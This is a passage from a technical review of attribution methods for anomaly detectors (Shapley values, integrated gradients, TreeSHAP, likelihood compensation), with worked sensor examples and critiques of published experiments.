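As with any model, Shapley values for an autoencoder depend on the reference values that replace absent features. If the autoencoder is linear, we can calculate exactly how. Let $\hat x$ be the reconstruction of $x$, and let $r$ be a reference point that is itself perfectly normal. The total error is a sum of terms that each involve one feature or a pair, and the Shapley value splits each pair's term equally. The result is

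$$\phi_i=(x_i-r_i)(x_i-\hat x_i).$$

If the reference is the reconstruction itself, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its raw squared error. For the sensor readings (0, 4), the reconstruction is (2, 2), so both features receive 4. With the reference (0, 0), the second feature receives all 8, and with (4, 4) the first feature does. Choosing a reference means assuming what the sensors should have shown.

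A fixed reference also makes the explanation depend on the normal level of the readings. Suppose three sensors always agree in normal data, and the third now reads 3 too high. With the reference (0, 0, 0), the readings (0, 0, 3) give attributions of 0, 0 and 6. The readings (5, 5, 8) contain the same fault and have the same score of 6, but their attributions are −5, −5 and 16. Replacing the third reading in (5, 5, 8) with 0 gives (5, 5, 0), which is much more anomalous, with a score of 16.7.

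In *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2023), the published version of their 2020 paper, Takeishi and Kawahara argue that a good reference should depend on the data point and on which features are absent. Antwarg and colleagues use KernelSHAP with references that depend on neither.

Averaging over the likely values of the absent features, given the others, is one way to meet this requirement. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, found an exact way to do this for probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that assumes normally distributed data. If $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones, the expected values of the absent features are

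$$E[x_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=C_{\bar S,S}\,C_{S}^{-1}\,x_S,$$

where the blocks of $C$ contain the covariances between the features, and every feature has an average of zero. A similar formula gives the remaining uncertainty, so the average score needs no sampling and no retraining. Takeishi criticises KernelSHAP for filling in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones. Reconstruction errors are useful for detecting anomalies precisely because features usually depend on one another.

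But Takeishi and Kawahara point out that the model learned these dependencies from normal data, so they may not be reliable when the known features are anomalous. Exact formulas also exist only for simple models. Their own method uses the lowest anomaly score that changes to the absent features can reach:

$$v(S)=\min_{y}\; e(y)\quad\text{with } y_S=x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x,$$

where $e$ is the anomaly score. If changing the absent features can make the point normal, then the known features are not anomalous on their own. The limit on distance keeps the comparison with normal states that resemble the flagged point. In practice, they use a penalty for moving away from $x$, and its strength made little difference to their results.

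### A worked example with three sensors

Take the readings (0, 0, 3) again, and ignore the distance limit. The reconstruction is (1, 1, 1), so the raw errors are 1, 1 and 4. The lowest reachable scores are:

| Known features | Best completion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any single one | All three equal | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 1.5, 3) | 4.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (1.5, 0, 3) | 4.5 |
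| All | (0, 0, 3) | 6 |

The third feature adds 0 if it enters first, 4.5 if it enters second and 6 if it enters last. The three positions are equally likely, so the feature's Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The other two features split the remaining 2.5 equally, at 1.25 each. The readings (5, 5, 8) produce the same attributions, so this method solves the problem with the normal level.

However, it doesn't isolate the odd feature. The third feature receives 58% of the Shapley total, compared with 67% of the raw error. A reading of 3 is not anomalous by itself, since (3, 3, 3) is normal. If the third feature enters first, the next feature receives the attribution for the mismatch between them, and the Shapley value weights all orders equally. Takeishi's conditional average gives almost the same split if the noise is small. The problem can be much worse with two dependent sensors. *On Using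 the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) found that a Shapley-based test could identify the healthy sensor as the faulty one almost every time.

The contributions when each feature enters last are 1.5, 1.5 and 6. These are the reconstruction-based contributions from fault diagnosis, which identify the faulty sensor when there is a single large fault. Unlike Shapley values, they don't add up to the score, but that seems to matter little for finding one broken sensor.

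The exact calculation needs a separate minimisation for every subset of features, which is too slow beyond about ten features. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore run the minimisation only for the empty set and for each single feature. For larger sets, they fill in the absent features by averaging these solutions. In the example, if the solution for the empty set is the nearest normal point, (1, 1, 1), this approximation gives about 1.18, 1.18 and 3.65, close to the exact values.

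### Experiments with altered features

Takeishi tested the conditional average on the specifications of cars and trucks sold in 2004, such as price, weight and engine size. He fitted PCA to 300 vehicles. In each of 87 others, he replaced one of the 11 features at a time with its highest value among the 87, which gave 957 trials. He then repeated the trials with the lowest value.

| Replacement | Attribution | Altered feature ranked first | Altered feature in top three |
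|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Raw errors | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Highest value | Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Lowest value | Raw errors | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest value | Shapley values | 48.4% | 71.0% |

Random guessing would rank the altered feature first in 9% of trials. Shapley values clearly did better than raw errors, but they put another feature first in more than half of the trials. In one trial, Takeishi altered a vehicle's weight, but engine size had the largest raw error. No method could succeed every time, because some vehicles already had the highest or lowest value, and replacing it changed nothing.

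He also compared the two attributions on ten real anomaly detection datasets. Their typical correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 and was above 0.9 on four datasets. Nobody knew which features had caused these anomalies, so the comparison can't show which attribution was right. It does suggest that raw errors often approximate these Shapley values reasonably well.

Takeishi and Kawahara ran a broader test with six datasets and four anomaly scores. They altered some of the features and measured how often an altered feature received a higher attribution than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.50. The table shows their results for the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a common type of autoencoder, when two features were altered.

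| Dataset | Raw errors | KernelSHAP | Lowest reachable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Network attacks | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Lymph node images | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Musk molecules | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Heart arrhythmia | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The new method beat KernelSHAP on every dataset, so the choice of replacement values matters. But the raw errors did about as well as the new method, and both averaged 0.91. In their 2020 draft, Takeishi and Kawahara suggest that raw errors worked well because the alterations were independent of the other features. Real faults often affect several features together.

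The new method is more useful for anomaly scores that don't split into one term per feature. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and score, its median was 0.89 with two altered features, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP. Integrated gradients also had a median of 0.89 but was less reliable. On a detector that combines an autoencoder with a density estimate, it scored below 0.50 on all six datasets, while the new method scored between 0.58 and 0.86.

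### Training a tree model to predict the error

Some researchers train a second model to predict the autoencoder's error and apply SHAP to that model. *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026) looks for unusual active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies. It trains a tree model to predict the reconstruction error from the input features and explains this model with TreeSHAP. *Methodology for contamination detection and reduction in fermentation processes using machine learning* uses a similar approach, but its tree model predicts the squared error of each feature separately. Oxygen uptake, agitation and pH often contributed to the errors in contaminated batches, which fits what biologists know about fermentation.

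This approach has the same weaknesses as a surrogate for cluster labels. It is also harder to justify, because an autoencoder can score any altered point directly. The tree model may be least accurate on anomalies, where the explanation matters most, because they are usually rare in its training data. In the example with two sensors, the total error is $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$, which a decision tree needs many splits to approximate.

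### Suspicious days in an options market

Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, used SHAP to examine an autoencoder's apparent false alarms. They tested detectors against the days listed in a July 2025 interim order, in which India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the BANKNIFTY share index to profit from options. The accusation is still in dispute. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported in October that a tribunal was considering the firm's request for more of the regulator's records.

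For each option and minute, the autoencoder used the option's price, its implied volatility (the size of future price swings that the price implies) and its Delta velocity. Delta is how much an option's price moves when the index moves by one point, and Delta velocity is how fast Delta changes after smoothing. Chen and Hybinette expected a sudden rise and fall of the index to produce two spikes in Delta velocity. They trained the autoencoder on data from 2022, set its thresholds on 2023 and tested it on 2024.

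The test year had 209 trading days, ten of which appear in the regulator's order. The autoencoder flagged 41 days, including all ten. Flagging 41 days at random would find about two of the ten. The other 31 alerts may be false alarms, but some may be manipulation that the regulator missed, because it examined only the 30 most profitable days minute by minute.

Chen and Hybinette calculated SHAP values for 64 rows of data from each flagged day, or 2,624 rows in total. Three features have only eight subsets, so they evaluated all of them instead of a sample. This makes the values exact for the 64 reference rows used to replace absent features, but different reference rows could give different values. On average, the option price received 40.5% of the absolute attribution, implied volatility 39.0%, and Delta velocity, the feature designed to reveal the manipulation, only 20.5%.

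Chen and Hybinette then compared the attribution profile of each unconfirmed day with the average profile of the ten listed days. The mean cosine similarity was 0.989, where 1 means identical proportions. They say this is consistent with the list of manipulated days being incomplete, but acknowledge that extreme days in general might have the same profile.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because with only three features and no negative values, very different profiles can be similar by this measure. A day with its attribution divided equally among the features would have a similarity of 0.965 to the average profile of all alerts. Chen and Hybinette also calculated profiles only for flagged days, so there is no baseline from ordinary days. They compared the listed days with ten unflagged days of similar volatility and found a difference in Delta velocity, but that was a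 comparison of the data, not the attributions.

The listed days suggest that the profile is not specific to one kind of trading. On two of the ten days, the regulator described sustained selling in the final hour rather than a sudden rise and fall. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts were for 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results moved the market. Chen and Hybinette say these days could reflect legitimate volatility, manipulation or both, and recommend using the alerts to decide which days to investigate first.

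## Classifiers trained to separate normal data from artificial anomalies

A classifier can also score new points, but unlike an autoencoder, which learns only from normal data, it needs examples of anomalies, and these are usually scarce. In *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, Sipple (2020) generates artificial anomalies by scattering random points over a box slightly larger than the range of the real data. A classifier then learns to tell the real points from the artificial ones. Sipple, who works at Google, developed the method to find failing climate-control equipment in office buildings.

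### Why the classifier learns a density

Let $p$ be the density of the real data and $q$ the density of the artificial points, with $r$ artificial points for each real one. Near a point $x$, real and artificial points occur in the proportion $p(x)$ to $r\,q(x)$. The best possible classifier outputs the share of real ones:

$$F(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+r\,q(x)}.$$

The odds $F/(1-F)$ are therefore $p/(rq)$, and their logarithm is

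$$\log\frac{F(x)}{1-F(x)}=\log p(x)-\log q(x)-\log r.$$

If $q$ is uniform, the last two terms are constant, so the log-odds equal $\log p$ plus a constant. Dividing the log-odds among the features then also divides the log density, and many detectors use the negative log density as their anomaly score.

Suppose the box has an area of 100, so $q$ = 0.01, and there are ten artificial points for each real one. Where the real data have a density of 0.9, the classifier outputs 0.9. At a density of 0.1 it outputs 0.5, and at 0.001 it outputs 0.01.

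Artificial anomalies were already a common heuristic when Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) worked out this connection in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. With a cut-off of 0.5, the best classifier flags the points where $p$ is below $rq$. They proved that as a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible, the region it flags approaches the correct one. This error rate can be estimated without any known anomalies, so it can also be used to compare detectors.

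Sipple instead justifies the method by arguing that artificial points rarely land among the normal data when there are many features, because normal data then fill only a tiny part of the box. He treats the points that do land there as labelling errors. But the derivation shows that they are not really errors, because the classifier can only estimate the ratio of real to artificial points where both occur.

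### Following a path from a normal point

The classifier's output is close to 0 for almost every clear anomaly, so its slope there is also close to zero and reveals little about the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a straight line between the point being explained and a reference point. In one of the paper's examples, a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x$ = 2 the slope is zero, but the slopes between 0 and 2 add up to the full change of 1.

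For an anomaly $x$ and a normal reference point $u$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$B_i=(u_i-x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x+\alpha(u-x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to $F(u)-F(x)$, which is close to 1 for a clear anomaly.

Unlike LRP, integrated gradients give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, but they can differ from Shapley values. Take the function min(x, y), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients credit the first number with the entire output of 1, while Shapley values give each number one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties, but Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs take the class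 of methods and the path as given.

Attributions for image classifiers often use a black image as the reference, but a heating device has no obvious equivalent. Sipple collects the training points that the classifier is most confident are normal and uses the one closest to the anomaly as the reference. So an anomaly in a thermostat's energy-saving mode is compared with normal readings in that mode, not with readings from office hours. The reference also shows a technician what values to expect.

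The closest normal point isn't always the state the device should have been in. In the earlier example with sensor readings (0, 0, 3), the closest normal point is (1, 1, 1). If the density depends only on the squared distance from normal, the attributions have the same 1:1:4 ratio as the raw reconstruction errors. If distance is instead the sum of absolute differences, the closest point is (0, 0, 0), and the third sensor receives all of the attribution.

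### Attributing the probability or the log density

Sipple applies integrated gradients to the classifier's output probability $F$ rather than to the log-odds. The derivation above therefore doesn't apply to his attributions, which can rank features differently from attributions of the log-odds.

Suppose the log-odds are 5 at the reference point. Along the path to the anomaly, the first feature lowers them by 10 at a steady rate. The second feature has no effect for the first 60% of the path and then lowers them by 20. When the second feature starts to have an effect, the log-odds are −1 and the probability has already fallen from 0.99 to 0.27.

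| Quantity explained | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-odds (log density) | 10 | 20 |
| Drop in probability | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Drop in probability with 55 times fewer artificial points | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The probability changes mainly near the boundary between normal and anomalous, so its attributions reflect what pushed the point across. The log-density attributions also reflect how far each feature moved after that. The last row shows the effect of using fewer artificial points, which raises all the log-odds by a constant, here 4. This reverses the ranking for the probability but leaves the log-density attributions unchanged. The log-odds therefore seem the better choice for attributing a density.

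### Detection results and use in buildings

Sipple tested a random forest and a neural network with negative sampling on five standard datasets with 4 to 36 features, and on data from 15 air-conditioning devices recorded over two weeks in October 2019. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve in percent; random guessing would give 50. The extended isolation forest is a version of the isolation forest (explained below) that cuts the data at random angles.

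| Dataset | Share of anomalies | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Extended isolation forest | Negative sampling, random forest | Negative sampling, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.9% | 53 | 85 | 93 | 80 | 86 |
| Space shuttle | 7% | 93 | 96 | 91 | 93 | 96 |
| Mammography | 2.3% | 71 | 77 | 86 | 85 | 84 |
| Mulcross (artificial) | 10% | 90 | 88 | 66 | 94 | 99 |
| Satellite | 32% | 51 | 67 | 71 | 65 | 73 |
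| Buildings | 3.2% | 76 | 71 | 80 | 95 | 93 |

Negative sampling did best by a wide margin on the building data. But anomalies there were defined as room temperatures below the heating setpoint or above the cooling setpoint, and all three values were among the features, so a one-line rule would have scored 100. The result shows that the classifiers can discover a relationship between features without being told about it, and do so better than the other detectors, but not how well they find other faults. Sipple also tuned every detector using labelled anomalies, which someone monitoring new equipment wouldn't have.

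The random forest did about as well as the neural network, but integrated gradients can't explain it because a forest's output is flat between splits. Sipple therefore used the neural network in practice. By 2020, it monitored more than 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings in California. Similar devices shared a detector, which was regularly retrained to account for seasonal changes. Staff reviewed the anomalies daily and called technical support for over 44% of them. The faults included stuck air dampers and failing sensors, while most of the other alarms came from unusual spaces such as laboratories.

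That is a useful rate for alarms raised without any labelled faults, but it doesn't measure how many faults the system missed. It also doesn't evaluate the attributions, which Sipple demonstrated only on two artificial points.

### Comparing the attributions with technicians' diagnoses

In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) extended the approach to any detector with usable gradients and tested the explanations. They also changed how the possible reference points are chosen. Random selection can miss a rare operating mode, so they cluster the confidently normal points and take a few from each cluster.

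For the test, technicians marked the features relevant to two real faults: a failing temperature sensor in an air-conditioning device and a failing fuel pump in a small aircraft. Each relevant feature received an equal share of a total of 1. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between the attributions and these shares. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the error of an attribution that assigns zero to every feature.

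| Fault | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | Zero for every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel pump (16 features) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Temperature sensor (12 features) | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest error on both faults, but only slightly lower than an empty explanation. This is partly because the error measure is strict. If two features are relevant, an attribution that gives everything to one of them has the same error as an empty explanation. The test covered hundreds of observations but only two faults, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods.

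A second test used 53 repairs of air-conditioning devices. In 51 of them, the attributions identified at least one feature associated with the part technicians replaced or adjusted. The result is encouraging, but a single matching feature counted as a success, and Sipple and Youssef don't compare the result with random guessing or another method.

They also describe a failure that made the hot water supplied to a device too cold. At 11:54, shortly after the failure began, 74% of the attribution went to the hot-water valve, which was fully open instead of half open. By 12:24 the device had also increased its airflow, and the two features received 43% and 41%. Both changes were responses to the cold water, not causes of it. Sipple and Youssef recommend looking at the earliest attributions, before the rest of the system reacts, but in this case even those pointed to a valve that was probably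 working as intended.

### Too few artificial points near the boundary

With many features, almost all uniformly drawn artificial points land far from the normal data. Suppose normal data fill the middle half of the range of every feature. With two features, 11% of the artificial points fall just outside the normal region but still within the middle 60% of both ranges. With 20 features, only about 4 in 100,000 fall that close. Many different boundaries then separate the two kinds of points almost perfectly, and the data barely determine which one the classifier learns.

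Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They found that when $p$ and $q$ differ by more than about 20 nats (a measure of how easily they can be told apart), a classifier can be nearly perfect and still estimate the ratio $p/q$ badly. In the example, each feature adds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, so 29 features are enough to pass that threshold. More data help very little, since the error in their experiment fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

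To address this, they create a chain of intermediate datasets between the real and the artificial points, estimate the density ratio for each neighbouring pair and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) criticises this method for training each classifier on one pair of datasets and then applying it to points from elsewhere. The paper instead trains a single classifier on several distributions.

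The chasm is a bigger problem for explanations than for detection. A detector only needs to put most anomalies on the correct side of the boundary, but integrated gradients use the classifier's slopes across the whole empty region, where those slopes depend largely on the network's design and training. Two networks could flag the same points but give different feature attributions, as with surrogates for clustering. Sipple found that detection held up on artificial data with 32 features, but did not test the attributions in the same way.

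### Other kinds of artificial points

Steinwart and colleagues stress that the choice of $q$ is part of the definition of an anomaly. A uniform $q$ is reasonable without further knowledge, but it depends on the scale chosen for each feature. For example, points spread evenly over a feature's range are no longer evenly spread if the feature is converted to a logarithmic scale.

Suppose two sensors have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Someone could create artificial points by shuffling each sensor's readings separately, which preserves the range of each sensor but breaks the link between them. The best classifier then gives the following log-odds, with one artificial point per real one and, for the uniform case, a box of 20 by 20:

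| Readings | Uniform artificial points | Shuffled artificial points |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1) | −5.0 | −8.2 |
| (4, 4) | −3.4 | 8.4 |

Both detectors flag (1, −1), where the sensors disagree. The uniform version also flags (4, 4), where the sensors agree on an extremely unusual value. The shuffled version scores that point as more normal than the average point, because shuffling would almost never produce such a pair. The attributions change too, since with shuffling they explain $\log p-\log q$ instead of $\log p$.

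Using known anomalies as the artificial points can cause a similar problem. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. It would label dangerously low blood pressure as normal, because such readings are even rarer among the sick patients than among the healthy ones. Lau and colleagues solve this by mixing the known anomalies with uniformly sampled points, which improved detection of both known and new kinds of anomalies in their experiments.

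### Copying an existing detector's flags

A surrogate model can be trained to explain an existing anomaly detector. It learns to predict which data points the detector flags or, like the tree models trained on autoencoder errors, the anomaly scores. Attributions computed for the surrogate can misrepresent the detector. Negative sampling avoids this risk because the classifier is itself the detector.

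Label fidelity is a particularly weak check here because flags are rare. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 points, a surrogate that never flags anything matches it on 99% of them. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021), in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, designed their surrogate method, PROTEUS, for such imbalanced data. It uses only a few features, so that people can plot the anomalies, and estimates how well the surrogate will predict the detector's decisions on new data. This estimate guards against an uninformative surrogate, but not against one that uses a linked feature in place of the one the detector uses, as in clustering.

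An analyst could prevent many of these swaps by having the detector label artificial points and training the surrogate on those as well. But if the detector is a collection of decision trees, the analyst doesn't need a surrogate.

### TreeSHAP on an isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. *RIFT* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which builds each tree from a random sample of the data. The algorithm picks a feature and a threshold at random, splits the sample in two, and repeats this on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The path length $h(x)$ is the number of splits between the top of the tree and the point $x$, and it tends to be short for anomalies.

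If the data has a single feature with values 0, 1, 2 and 10, the first threshold has an 80% probability of falling between 2 and 10, which isolates the 10 immediately. On average, isolating the 10 takes 1.2 splits and isolating the 1 takes 2.9.

The anomaly score compares the average path length over all trees, $\bar h(x)$, with the length $c(n)$ expected for a sample of $n$ points:

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}.$$

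For samples of 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A point whose average path is 10.2 splits long scores 0.5, and one whose average path is 5 splits long scores 0.71.

TreeSHAP can divide the path length exactly among the features, because each tree returns a number. Common software explains the path length rather than the score, so a negative value means that a feature shortened the path and made the point look more anomalous. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) proposes a simpler attribution, which credits each feature with the average amount by which its splits shorten the path.

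*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) applies SHAP to an isolation forest used to detect improper access to patient records. Real access logs are hard to share, so Hoang simulated 1,000 sessions at eight healthcare providers, 200 of them anomalous. The anomalies followed fixed patterns, such as opening a record at another provider without a referral, at night, or more than 14 days after the patient's discharge.

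The feature with the highest average absolute SHAP value (0.6) was whether the provider differed from the patient's usual one, followed by the hour of day (0.38). Hoang takes this as quantitative evidence that these features distinguish improper access from normal use. The SHAP values can't establish that, because the forest found only about 9% of the anomalies, so they mostly explain a model that failed to recognise improper access. An isolation forest is also trained without labels, and any unusual value can shorten a path, even if it is unrelated to misuse. The agreement with expert opinion is circular, because Hoang used expert opinion to decide which sessions counted as anomalous. Running the same analysis on simulated logs without anomalies would show how much of the ranking comes from ordinary variation.

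The reported numbers are also doubtful. One plot shows SHAP values for the provider feature near −4 or above +4, which doesn't fit an average absolute value of 0.6. These values are also too large to be contributions to a score between 0 and 1. If they are contributions to path length, then unless the sign was reversed, positive values mean that a session looks more normal, which is the opposite of Hoang's reading. A simpler set of rules found every anomaly in a smaller dataset according to the abstract, but none according to the results section.

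The plots could still help a reviewer assess individual alerts, once the sign is clear. In one example, a nurse opened a record at 2:15 a.m. at a different provider, 18 days after the patient's discharge. The attribution lists the circumstances that made the session stand out, and the reviewer can check whether there was a referral.

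## Tests in which the faulty feature is known

In Takeishi's test with planted anomalies in car specifications, Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in about half the trials. Tests like this can also show why an attribution goes wrong. The simplest case, with two sensors and one fault, is small enough to work out by hand.

### Two sensors and one fault

In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag study a test that decides for each sensor separately whether it is faulty. For any set of sensors $S$, they use the anomaly score

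$$v(S)=-\log p(x_S),$$

where $p(x_S)$ is the density of those sensors' readings in normal operation. Absent sensors drop out of the formula, so it needs no reference values. The test flags a sensor if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. Blum and colleagues compare it with a simpler test that applies a threshold to $v(\{i\})$, the score of sensor $i$ on its own, which is a single term in the Shapley formula.

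For independent sensors, the two tests are the same. The joint density is then a product of the individual densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Sensor $i$ therefore adds the same amount to any set it joins:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=-\log p(x_i)=v(\{i\}).$$

The Shapley value averages these identical contributions, so it also equals $v(\{i\})$. The simpler test makes the same decisions but needs only one density, instead of one for every subset of sensors. In simulations with a standard deviation of 2 and a fault that added 10 to one reading, both tests were wrong 0.87% of the time.

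Blum and colleagues then simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added faults of 1 to 20 units to the second one only. As the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy first sensor approached one. The simpler test's false alarm rate for that sensor stayed constant because the fault doesn't change the first sensor's reading. These are simulation results rather than a proof, but a small example shows the mechanism.

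Suppose two sensors have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ = 0.9, and they read (0, 3). The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average, taking spread and correlation into account. For normally distributed data it is twice the negative log density, apart from a constant. For these two sensors it is

$$d^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{9}{0.19}\approx 47.4.$$

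On its own, each sensor's score is its squared reading, which is 0 for the first and 9 for the second. The Shapley values follow from the two orders of entry:

| Order of entry | Credit to sensor 1 | Credit to sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1, then sensor 2 | 0 | 47.4 |
| Sensor 2, then sensor 1 | 38.4 | 9 |
| Average | 19.2 | 28.2 |

The healthy sensor receives 40% of the score. When the second sensor is added first, its reading of 3 implies that the first should read about 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The first sensor's actual reading of 0 is more than six standard deviations below that, so it is given a large share of the score for being normal when the other sensor is not. In normal data each sensor's Shapley value averages 1, so the healthy sensor's value of 19.2 would exceed any reasonable threshold. Doubling the fault to 6 raises that value to 76.7, although the healthy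 sensor still reads 0. Replacing absent features with the values that give the lowest reachable score, as Takeishi and Kawahara do, doesn't solve this problem, because it gives exactly the same attributions here if the search has no distance limit.

The Shapley values still rank the sensors correctly, because with two sensors the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between the individual scores (here, 28.2 − 19.2 = 9 − 0). An engineer who checks only the top-ranked sensor would check the same one under either method. The failure affects someone who uses the size of a Shapley value to decide whether a particular sensor is faulty.

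The simpler test also has a weakness, because it ignores the correlation. The readings (1.5, −1.5) have a squared distance of 45, so they are almost as anomalous as (0, 3). But each individual score is only 2.25, and 13% of normal readings are at least that extreme. The Shapley values are 22.5 each, which is large enough to indicate a fault, but because they are equal, they don't show which sensor is faulty. Blum and colleagues don't report how many faults each test misses when the sensors are correlated. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, prove that the two tests have different error rates for some common distributions of correlated readings, including the normal distribution, but that difference alone doesn't make the simpler test better in every case.

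### When the anomaly is a wrong prediction

Some detectors predict one quantity from others and raise an alarm when the observed value $y$ is far from the prediction $f(x)$. For example, a model might predict a building's energy use from the weather and the time of day. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves that when Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME are used to explain the gap $f(x)-y$, their attributions do not depend on $y$.

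For Shapley values, every marginal contribution is the difference between two gaps. If $f_S$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, then

$$(f_{S\cup\{i\}}-y)-(f_S-y)=f_{S\cup\{i\}}-f_S,$$

and the observed value cancels. Integrated gradients add up slopes, and subtracting a constant from a function doesn't change its slope. LIME fits a linear model near the point, and the constant only changes the intercept. All three methods explain why the prediction is high or low, not why it was wrong.

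Idé and Abe propose an alternative called likelihood compensation. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to the inputs that would make the observed value normal, by minimising

$$\frac{\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

The first term is the remaining gap, measured against the model's usual error $\sigma$. The other two keep the changes small and limit them to a few features. The change to each feature is its attribution.

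Take the model $f=2x_1+x_2$ at the point (3, 1), where it predicts 7. With (0, 0) as the reference and very weak penalties, the two methods give:

| Observed value | Gap, $f(x)-y$ | Shapley values of the gap | Likelihood compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −5 | 6 and 1 | +2 and +1 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 and 1 | −2 and −1 |

The Shapley values are the same even when the prediction is perfect. Likelihood compensation gives zero in that case, and otherwise its signs show which way the inputs would have to move. For example, an observed value of 12 would have been normal at (5, 2). But the changes to the two inputs always have a ratio of 2 to 1 because of the model's weights. In a linear model, the observed value affects the size and sign of the attributions but not their ranking.

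The cancellation also requires the signed gap. If an analyst attributes the squared gap instead, the first feature's Shapley value is −102 for an observed value of 12 and 18 for an observed value of 2. The negative value means the feature brought the prediction closer to the observed value than the reference would have. Autoencoder scores are sums of squared errors, so Shapley values of the total score do depend on the errors. Idé and Abe applied the standard methods only to the signed gap, so their experiments don't measure how well the methods work on the squared gap.

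The first experiment with likelihood compensation used two points on an artificial surface that had the same inputs, but one lay a unit above the prediction and the other a unit below. Likelihood compensation changed the main input in opposite directions for the two points, while every other method gave them identical attributions. The next experiment used public data on Boston house prices. For the most anomalous district, likelihood compensation lowered the number of rooms, meaning that the homes had too many rooms for such a low price. LIME gave the number of rooms a positive score, which only reflects that prices generally rise with size.

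Shapley values need reference points, and the choice of these points was a further problem on these data. Idé and Abe drew ten random sets of 100 points. For another anomalous district, the attribution to the number of rooms varied so much between sets that its standard deviation was larger than the attribution itself.

On the five most anomalous points in each of three public datasets, likelihood compensation and LIME largely agreed on the most important quarter of the features, with an average overlap between 80% and 100%. This fits the linear example, where the observed value doesn't affect the ranking. Nobody knew which features were responsible for these anomalies, so the agreement doesn't show that either method was right.

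A case from an office building in India comes closer to having a known answer. A commercial tool predicted the building's hourly energy use from 12 features describing the weather and the time. In one month of data, 2 October and 18–20 October were clearly anomalous. Around 19 October, a Thursday, likelihood compensation mainly changed the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, because the building's energy use resembled that of a weekend. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, but the tool's inputs did not identify holidays. Idé and Abe conclude that the equipment was probably fine and the model lacked a holiday calendar.

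They could compare their method only with LIME and with each feature's distance from its average, because the other methods needed training data as references and they had none. LIME showed little beyond the usual weekly pattern. Their method always changes the inputs, so it can't identify a fault that lies elsewhere, such as in a broken energy meter. Idé and Abe consider the problem ill-posed when the observed value itself is badly wrong. In *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), they extend the approach to give a probability distribution for each feature's attribution, which shows how certain the attribution is.

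### Shifted features and broken correlations

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, September 2026) introduces a detector called WAND. Its benchmark compares WAND's built-in explanations with SHAP, LIME and two other detectors on two kinds of planted anomaly.

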